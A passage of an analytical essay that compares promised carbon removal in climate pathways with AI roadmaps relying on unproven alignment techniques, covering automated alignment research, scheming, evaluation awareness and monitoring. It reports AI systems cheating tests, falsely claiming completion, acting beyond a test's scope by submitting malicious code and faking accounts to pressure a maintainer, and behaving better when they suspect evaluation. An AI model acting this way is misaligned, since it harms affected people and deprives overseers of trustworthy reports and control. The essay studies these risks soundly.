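The lower numbers are harder to interpret. The advertisement that presented removal as an alternative to cuts asked people to support the group's work on removal. Someone who ignored it may have disliked removal and still wanted cuts, which is the opposite of moral hazard. The "don't be distracted" version did ask for support for cuts, but it was about twice as long as the plain message, so some users may have stopped reading. Signing up for a newsletter is also a much smaller act than voting for a carbon tax.

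Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, asked 2,891 Americans about direct air capture. They varied whether the text called it essential or dependent on how much countries cut emissions, and whether it would remove past or future emissions. The wording made little difference to support. People who worried more about climate change were more in favour of the technology, even though they were also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

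The experiments make it unlikely that promised removals delay emission cuts much through public opinion, at least in the United States, where nearly all the participants lived. They provide little evidence about ministers, oil companies or model builders, the groups Anderson and Peters had in mind. Merk and Wagner suspect that any real effect depends more on vested interests and on what policymakers believe the public thinks.

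### Whether cuts would have been larger

The timing of emissions offers little support for the view that promised removals delayed cuts, and it doesn't fit the claim by Dyke and colleagues that net zero caused emissions to "soar". Emissions rose through the 1990s, before removals entered the models, and BECCS became common in pathways only after about 2005. Emissions growth then slowed sharply as removals became standard. Cheap solar power and slower growth in coal use are more likely reasons for the slowdown than anything in the pathways, and emissions might have fallen outright if nobody had expected removals.

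Even a modest delay would matter. Suppose the promise of removals made the world start its cuts five years later than it otherwise would have, with the rest of the schedule shifted by the same amount. At 43 Gt a year, the extra warming would be:

5 × 43 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.10°C

Nobody has shown whether promised removals delayed emission cuts, or by how long. Measuring the delay would require knowing what governments would have done if modellers had left removals out of their pathways, and there are at least two plausible answers.

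Without the promise of removals, governments might have chosen a weaker target, whereas critics usually imagine the same target with steeper cuts. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson said that meeting 1.5°C without removals would require the world economy to decarbonise fully within a decade. Governments told this in 2015 might have given up on 1.5°C and settled for 2.5°C. If RCP2.6 helped to produce the Paris Agreement, as Beck and Mahony argue, then removals also helped to produce a stricter goal and some of the climate laws and net-zero dates that followed from it. The assumption of future removals could have both weakened near-term cuts and strengthened long-term ambition, and the evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

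Promised removals therefore seem to have made delay easier to defend, and in a few cases, such as the CCS-ready power plants, a promised technology probably contributed to it. But free-riding and the cost of replacing fossil fuels are enough to explain most of the slow progress, even if the models had no influence on it.

Anderson and Peters's advice doesn't depend on settling this. It rests on the lopsided outcomes in their comparison, which are the same whether or not past promises caused delay. What has changed is the range of targets to which a government can apply it. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the time available is twice the carbon budget divided by yearly emissions:

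for 1.5°C: 2 × 150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 7 years

for 2°C: 2 × 1,055 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 49 years

Without any removal, the world would have to stop emitting carbon dioxide by about 2033 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. No government is planning for this. For an even chance of 2°C, the world would have until about 2075. Anderson and Peters wanted better odds, which would require an earlier date. Even aviation and cement would have to reach zero emissions. But a government can still plan for 2°C as if removal will not work at scale, and use any removal that becomes available to lower the temperature further.

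## AI roadmaps that assume safety techniques not yet shown to work

Several published plans for building very capable AI also start from a safe outcome and depend on techniques that nobody has yet shown to work. These techniques are meant to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Developers now do this largely by having people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, then training the model to produce answers that rate well. This method stops working once the raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. The plans therefore have to rely on another method for systems that outperform their supervisors, and most involve using AI to help invent it.

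### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team with a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, and admitted that it did not yet have a solution.

The plan's central technique was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable ones. To align the automated researcher, the team wanted AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would then deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. This is a sensible check, but it covers only the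 kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to produce.

OpenAI addressed the possibility of failure in two footnotes. In one, it conceded that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, or might behave worse in use than in training. In the other, it hoped that the team's findings would "let us and the community plan appropriately" if the team fell short of very high confidence. The company did not say that it would hold back more capable models in that case.

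OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The plan, which had a deadline of July 2027, collapsed before anyone could learn whether its technique worked. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that "alignment is not solved".

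### Using each system to align the next

The idea of automated alignment research outlived the team. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a typical version based on several published proposals. They work at the AI Security Institute and are critical of the plan, which goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build an AI agent, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
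2. Human researchers and many copies of Agent 0 work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, Agent 1.
3. They combine the evidence into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 joins the research and helps to align Agent 2.
5. The cycle repeats, and people hand over more of the work each time.

Step 1 assumes that developers can align the first agent with techniques they already have, since no earlier agent exists to help. Steps 3 and 4 assume that somebody can tell a sound assessment from a flawed one, even when agents did most of the research behind it. The plan's supporters hope that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, each will be able to handle the new problems that the next one raises.

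Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones did. The chance that ten in a row succeed is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If each handover had a 99% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 90%. The chance would probably change from one handover to the next. Later agents would be better researchers and might notice an earlier mistake, but their successors would also be harder to check.

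### Google DeepMind's methods for use at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach, which they call exploratory. Their goal, more modest than OpenAI's, is to avoid severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

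They thought such systems plausible by 2030, so they favoured "anytime" methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training. Other approaches might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. Their approach is less goal-led than OpenAI's because it starts from tools that are at least close to ready.

It still needs AI to help people supervise systems they can't supervise alone. It also relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. Developers need this assumption to hold so they can test each generation and find their mistakes while the systems are still manageable.

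Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence in case alignment fails. Developers would treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This can work as long as the monitors can keep up with the model.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has two endings. In both, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the ending they found most plausible, in which the company races on. They then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, and wrote the slowdown ending. The slowdown ending is therefore a goal-led scenario, and they state that it is not a recommendation.

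In this ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to models that reason in plain English. Researchers read the reasoning to see what a model is up to. They avoid training it to look good, since a model could then learn to hide its intentions. The new models follow in quick succession:

| Model | Speeds up AI research | Aligned? | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | 70-fold | No | Nobody reliably |
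| Safer-1 | 20-fold | No | Humans |
| Safer-2 | More capable than Safer-1 | Yes | Humans |
| Safer-3 | 200-fold | Expected to be | Safer-2 |

The biggest assumption is the step from Safer-1 to Safer-2. In about a month, hundreds of researchers find a training method that gives a model the right goals, where earlier methods had only made it appear to have them. The scenario lists techniques that might contribute, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. Humans can check Safer-2 by reading its reasoning, but they can't check Safer-3 this way and have to trust Safer-2's account. The strategy then is to repeat that step "ad infinitum".

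The LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* points out a second requirement, that models that reason in readable English be capable enough to do most of the research. The post argued in 2025 that they probably wouldn't be, based on benchmark trends that later models have exceeded. The requirement still remains because a company that finds a faster way for models to reason has a strong incentive to use it.

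### The plans of 2026

Kokotajlo has since helped write Plan A, a roadmap that its authors do recommend. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan calls for an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. AI companies would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The plan still depends on alignment research succeeding, but it allows much more time for that research than the slowdown ending does.

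Its authors also publish their odds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. The chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is then:

0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% to 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

This isn't their estimate of the chance of a good future, because other routes could also turn out well. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's fallback if China refuses any deal: the United States should develop AI as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

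Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should grow more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. That November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

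Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of its successors. As worded, the proposal seems to let the company use the model for alignment research during that period, which would give safety work a short head start in each cycle.

Lifland welcomed the waiting period but expects safety to require many years of slowdown, and he called the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Anthropic's promise to stop is a stronger fallback than anything in OpenAI's 2023 plan. But the promise would take effect only if Anthropic recognised the danger, so it depends on the same safety assessments as the rest of the plan.

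### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues think those assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They examine how research could look convincing and lead developers to believe that a misaligned system is safe. They set aside cases where agents sabotage the research, and cases where nobody finds a solution and developers know they have failed.

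The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can verify the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but there is no clear standard for judging a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. People still judge some fuzzy tasks well, but they make systematic errors on others.

Much of alignment research depends on judgement because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and judge what the results mean for the powerful system. If developers train AI agents on human ratings of such judgements, the agents learn to produce whatever the raters find convincing.

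Human scientists also go wrong, sometimes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In most sciences, such errors are tolerable because later work exposes them. In alignment, people could discover the error by releasing a misaligned system.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones, because training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may later rely on arguments that no human can follow.

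Some evidence comes from coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. This sort of cheating is easy to spot when the tester knows that the task is impossible. The worry is about cheating on research questions that nobody knows are impossible.

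The amount of work is another obstacle. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text 10,000 agents would produce if each wrote 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 860 billion tokens a day

A thousand full-time researchers can read about 86 million words a day, averaged over the week, so they would see roughly one part in 10,000 of what the AI systems write. Supervisors could rely on summaries, since nobody manages a large laboratory by reading every note. But other AI systems would have to write those summaries, and people would need a reason to trust them.

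Lermen also argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because researchers can measure capability gains immediately with benchmarks. Anthropic has already used automated agents to work on the open alignment problem of how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. That problem is a good place to start because researchers can score progress on it, but success there would be weak evidence that agents can make progress on alignment questions that can't be scored.

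### Evidence and safeguards that fail together

Even if every study is correct, people can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues stress that the studies behind a safety assessment share methods and assumptions, so they can all mislead in the same direction.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all five is:

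0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose half of those passes happen because, one time in ten, the model recognises the style of testing and passes everything. It still has a 20% chance of passing any single test, but its chance of passing all five is now about 10%, some 300 times higher than if the tests were independent. If a researcher starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and a model that isn't scheming always passes, then after five passes the researcher should still see a 9% chance of scheming, rather than the 0.03% implied by independent tests.

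Automated research could make this worse because a thousand copies of one agent share the same weights and may all make the same mistake, whereas two human teams with different training will probably make different ones. Agents could also produce far more studies than people do, which would make the overlaps harder to trace.

Many developers now rely on "defence in depth", which means stacking several imperfect protections so that one holds when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed in the same circumstances, the combined failure rate would still be 10%.

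To see which extreme is closer to the truth, they checked seven techniques against seven general failure conditions. The techniques include training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations. One failure condition is a high "safety tax", where the safer system costs so much or performs so poorly that companies won't use it. Another is an extreme or sudden rise in capabilities, which Google DeepMind's continuity assumption largely rules out. If that assumption is false, several techniques could fail at the same time.

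Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though the overlap varies a good deal. They argue for this without experiments, so their conclusion is a reason for caution but doesn't provide a failure rate. They left monitoring out of the comparison and consider it promising because it works so differently from the other techniques. They think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when all the others do.

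### The case that the plan can work

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defends the plan while accepting many of these dangers. The plan needs only an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so Carlsmith thinks people often ask the wrong question when they ask whether humans alone could align a superintelligence. Building the research AI is no harder than aligning a superintelligence and probably much easier, and once it exists, the remaining research can go much faster.

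Speed is a large part of the argument. If AI accelerates the development of more capable AI while a small number of humans do all the safety research, Carlsmith expects them to run out of time unless the world slows that development considerably.

Carlsmith names three conditions for success. People have to be able to evaluate the research. They have to prevent scheming, or else get good, safe work out of AI systems that scheme. They also have to provide enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith considers failure on any of the three "unfortunately plausible".

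For the first condition, Carlsmith suggests that developers begin by automating experimental alignment research, then use it to improve their ways of evaluating the rest. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on whether models that behave well on checkable tasks also behave well on tasks that are harder to check. Much alignment research is experimental, and people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. Their record is much weaker on questions that experiments can't settle, such as what it means for a system to be aligned at all.

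People could monitor the research throughout and step in when they see a problem. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because it limits the use of AI in other sciences too. But Carlsmith warns that a solution driven by those fields might come too late.

The main disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is about the experimental research. An experiment can show that a training method made today's model more honest on a certain test, but a safety assessment also requires judging whether the method will still work on a more capable successor, which no experiment on today's model can settle directly. The critics have the better argument here, though they haven't shown that the resulting errors would be large. They propose two remedies close to Carlsmith's: learning to predict how training carries over to harder tasks, and using AI to help people check difficult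 work. Both sides want this research done, but the critics argue that developers shouldn't rely on the chain until the research succeeds.

Carlsmith also considers what options would remain if automated alignment research failed. The problem might turn out to be easy, or AI progress might be slow enough for humans to solve it. Governments might agree on a long pause, or AI might help scientists run detailed copies of human brains on computers and so multiply human researchers. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on any of these. A failed attempt could still produce evidence of danger, which might persuade people to slow down.

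Some critics reject the plan without examining its techniques. They argue that a company that leaves alignment to future AI is admitting that it doesn't expect to solve the problem itself. They add that it would be using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, where failure could kill everyone, and that in any other field this would be reason enough not to go ahead. The best reply is that if careful companies stop, less careful ones will build the same systems with worse methods. This may justify continuing, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to work. It is also a reason to tell the public how risky the plan is, as Plan A does.

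### What tests of current models have found

The first step of the chain needs an agent that stays within its instructions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that some models had gone outside the intended limits of its cybersecurity tests. One task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and these actions affected real people and organisations.

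UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. It happened in a hacking test with the safeguards off, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. The behaviour also needn't count as scheming, since a model can overstep its limits while pursuing the task its testers set. But an agent that does this is a poor starting point for a plan in which every later system depends on it.

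The second assumption, that people can check the results, has also become harder to defend. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, developers can learn less from good results about how it will behave in real use. Many separate tests can also share this weakness and all be wrong together.

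A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's measure looks for signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this threshold, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema finds the exact meaning of the figure unclear and objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

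Lermen reports that in an earlier experiment on Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, internal measurements detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, so the tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

Monitoring, the fallback in Google DeepMind's approach, is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable, often by reading its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests of new models show many of these properties weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

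## How far the comparison between carbon removal and AI safety techniques holds

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, compare AI with power generation. They worry about AI that combines great capability with agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning, a cluster of traits they call "Property X". A very capable system with little of it, or a weak system with a lot, worries them less. Their analogy works like this:

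| Power generation | AI |
|---|---|
| Total generating capacity | Capability |
| Carbon emissions | Property X |
| Perfect carbon capture | Solved alignment |
| A cap on energy use | A cap on capability |
| Low-carbon power | Capable systems with little Property X |

Perfect carbon capture would let people burn fossil fuels without warming the planet, much as solving alignment would let them build very capable agents without risking catastrophe. Without those solutions, the world has to limit its total use of energy and AI or shift towards safer kinds of both. Matteucci and colleagues would ideally pursue all three options at once.

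Matteucci and colleagues draw their analogy with carbon capture and storage (CCS) at the power station, which has to work while the plant is running, whereas carbon removal can come decades after the emission. Alignment is closer to CCS in this respect, because a developer needs it before switching on a dangerous system. Their paper also doesn't discuss climate pathways, so it doesn't support the further parallels with fixed targets, discounting, unpublished failures and delayed cuts. Those are inferences from comparing the two histories.

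### A fixed goal with few routes left

BECCS entered the models because modellers had fixed the target and assumed a limit on how fast emissions could fall. An AI plan can come to depend on safety techniques in the same way. Amodei wants companies to build powerful AI safely and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". If a halt is ruled out, safety techniques have to arrive roughly on schedule, even if development slows down as he wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

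Other plans give alignment research as long as it needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe applications. But the two countries don't trust each other, so each would need to be able to verify what the other is doing, and much of the technology for that doesn't exist yet either. The IEA made a similar trade in its 2021 pathway, which relied less on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and more on hydrogen than other pathways did.

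Carbon removal and AI safety techniques are the closest of the parallels because, in both fields, people who ruled out the slower or more restrictive options ended up depending on a technique that nobody had shown to work.

### Why safety work gets postponed

Discounting explains much of the late carbon removal in least-cost models, but it explains very little about AI plans, because their deadlines are so close. At 5% a year, a cost 54 years away almost vanishes, but one four years away, the length of OpenAI's 2023 deadline, still counts for 82% of its value:

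1 ÷ 1.05^4 ≈ 0.82

AI companies' incentive to postpone difficult safety work resembles the free-riding that slowed emission cuts. A company that delays a system to do this work loses ground to its rivals, while most of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on other people. This makes governments a better comparison for AI companies than the calculations in climate models.

The carbon budget also let modellers cancel a tonne emitted today with a tonne removed in 2080. AI has no equivalent, since aligning next year's model doesn't undo what this year's model has done. Developers instead postpone alignment research, which they hope to do with the help of more capable systems.

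### Plans that can't fail on paper

Failed model runs rarely reached the IPCC's collection, so strict targets looked easier to meet than they were. Nobody keeps a collection of AI roadmaps, and a company that finds no safe route has little reason to publish its roadmap. AI 2027 is an exception because it includes an ending in which humans lose control.

AI scenarios also lack a check that climate models have. When a climate model can't meet its limit, the program reports that there is no solution, and the modeller learns something even if nobody publishes the result. A scenario writer can nearly always invent an event that gets the story past an obstacle. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, warns that writing a detailed scenario may make the writer more confident in it while they are still confused about the parts they skipped.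 This is because people tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

### Does the promise of alignment weaken restraint?

Nobody could show that a government had emitted more because it expected removals. The evidence on AI is more direct, because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about the link between continuing to build AI and expecting it to be safe. He gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it lost its belief in the third. Taken literally, this means the company keeps building partly because it expects safety techniques to work. But the other two reasons might be enough to keep it going, just as free-riding might have kept emissions high if nobody had thought of BECCS.

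Two of the leading developers did hold something back in late 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In September it cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the authorised scope of a task and at reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). An automated alignment researcher would need to do both well.

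On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and that the company will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

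Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports a much smaller effect on what AI can do. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, which the group considers a slight underestimate. That delay is only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks because the rest of the company's research continues. Both could be right, since Amodei is considering Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

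The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods of the kind Amodei proposed:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group that wants a slowdown of many years. They assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout. The longer estimate also assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

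ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to inspect its internal data, found the company improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. At that rate, an advance that used to take a year would take six months, leaving 26 fewer weeks for safety work. Even if Anthropic had stopped everything for six weeks, it would have recovered less than a quarter of that time.

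Some commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have moved the price. The 100 reassigned employees may matter more than the delay, particularly if they stay in safety work.

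OpenAI has also become more cautious about its goal since its 2023 plan to align superintelligence. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

The promise of future techniques hasn't removed all restraint, since companies have stopped a product after poor test results and delayed a training run because they wanted better alignment. But the restraint so far is small compared with the speed of development. Whether companies would have held back more if they had expected alignment research to fail is as hard to establish as whether emissions would have fallen further without the promise of carbon removal.

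### Where the two cases differ

The climate comparison has limits. The AI Futures Project warns that plans for AI often rest on bad analogies, and gives retraining as an example. Earlier waves of automation moved workers into new jobs, but an AI that can do all knowledge work may soon do the new jobs too.

The biggest difference is in measurement. Carbon removal figures can be badly wrong, as they were for Orca in Iceland, but official records of the tonnes revealed that error. Second Thoughts' 2023 blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that warming is objectively measurable, unlike AI capabilities and especially AI risks. Matteucci and colleagues admit that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it directly, so they rated several systems by their own judgement, putting ChatGPT at low to medium. A government that relies on BECCS will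 find out when nobody builds the plants, but a company could believe it had solved alignment when it hadn't.

Partial success is also worth less in AI safety than in carbon removal. Removing 500 Gt of carbon dioxide instead of 1,000 Gt still lowers the temperature by about 0.2°C. Many AI risks, such as spam and job losses, also grow gradually. The Second Thoughts post makes one exception, the point at which a system could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point lies. Partly aligning a system that has passed it might achieve very little.

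*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer with a long career in climate work, warns against treating a single threshold as a cliff edge. Climate campaigners came to see 1.5°C this way, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, and in 2024 the campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The writer suspects that debates about when human-level AI will arrive are creating another imaginary cliff. That may well be true of the date, but losing control of AI could be a real cliff, unlike passing 1.5°C.

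A world that overshoots 1.5°C can still bring the temperature back down, even if the sea level stays higher. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, and a smaller loss of control might also be permanent. This strengthens Anderson and Peters's argument against relying on an unproven technique, but it isn't evidence of how likely the technique is to fail.

Other differences make AI easier to deal with than climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter, so fewer parties have to agree. Slow permits and lawsuits also tend to help AI safety, whereas in climate policy they hold up wind farms as well as coal plants. But people expect benefits from AI that nobody expected from fossil fuels, such as a cure for cancer, which makes restraint harder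 to argue for. The number of parties could also grow. According to Axios, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, also aims to spread power across more companies and countries.

AI also develops over years rather than decades. Someone who promised BECCS for 2080 will never have to answer for it, while OpenAI's promise is due in July 2027. But climate modellers had twenty years to notice that hardly anyone was building BECCS plants, and AI developers may get only a few chances to notice a similar failure.

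The best argument against the comparison is that AI may help to produce the missing technique. Burning more coal has never improved carbon removal, but a more capable model may be a better alignment researcher, so going ahead could make sense in a way that continuing to emit does not. This depends on how much each kind of research speeds up:

safety work per step in capability = safety speed-up ÷ capability speed-up

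If AI doubles the pace of capability work but makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, developers will have done 25% less safety work by the time they reach each new level of capability. Safety research has to speed up at least as much as capability research to keep its present share, and Lermen expects it to lag behind.

The low-demand pathway P1 reached 1.5°C without any BECCS, but pausing AI development doesn't remove the need for alignment. A ten-year halt would give researchers more time, though they would still need a solution before anyone built a superintelligent agent. The nearest equivalent of P1 is to settle for a different goal and use capable systems with little Property X. Matteucci and colleagues argue that these could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, including new drugs and materials.

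They expect such limits to hurt most where AI needs high autonomy and long-term planning, as in autonomous scientific discovery. Automated alignment research is one form of that. A government can build wind farms and test CCS at the same time, but a developer who gives up autonomous research agents also gives up the plan to have them solve alignment. They describe a compromise in which a heavily automated research process inside the laboratory would produce narrow tools for everyone else, though the system doing the research would then be the most dangerous one.

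### Checks for an AI plan

Some of the checks that exposed the climate pathways' dependence on carbon removal would also work for AI plans. The most informative check was to rerun the model without carbon removal. AI planners can do the same by describing what happens if alignment research fails. For example, the company might stay at its present level of capability or restrict itself to narrower systems. The goal may then be out of reach, which readers ought to know.

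Scenario writers can also state how much of the result depends on the technique. The IEA did this in 2021 for technologies not yet on the market. Plan A gives odds for the plan as a whole. Adding separate odds for a world in which alignment research fails would go further.

The climate pathways never had a date for giving up. Modellers moved the deadlines as they passed, and UNEP kept its old 1.5°C scenario until it was out of reach. Anthropic's delay has a date, January, but the announced test is whether the company itself is satisfied. A test written down beforehand would be harder to relax, especially if an outsider judged the result. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee, so it may already have people who could judge it.

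*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to find where such checks are needed. Whoever proposes a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives. "What if?" questions then test the hopeful assumptions, such as what if alignment is much harder than the writer expected. The AI Futures Project treats such a story as a minimum requirement, like the drawings a builder submits when bidding for a contract.

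The group caught a mistake of its own this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but much of the technology for verifying the agreement didn't exist. The writers added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. Climate modellers did much the same when they added BECCS after their runs failed. But the group also usefully changed its present priorities, because someone would have to start that programme now, whereas modellers could add BECCS to a pathway without anyone building a plant.

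A scenario also follows only one path, and readers can mistake its order of events for advice. In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says starting with domestic rules may be better in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to release a superintelligent system safely in 2029 and is counting on AI agents to solve alignment by the middle of 2028. The agents report success on time, but the human reviewers can't agree on whether the result is sound. With a rival two months behind, the company has a strong incentive to accept the result, and its plan doesn't include any conditions for stopping.

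The company now adds some odds. It gives the agents a 60% chance of finding a technique that works well enough for an 80% chance of a safe outcome. Otherwise it would halt and ask governments to restrain its rivals, which it thinks would end safely 30% of the time:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%

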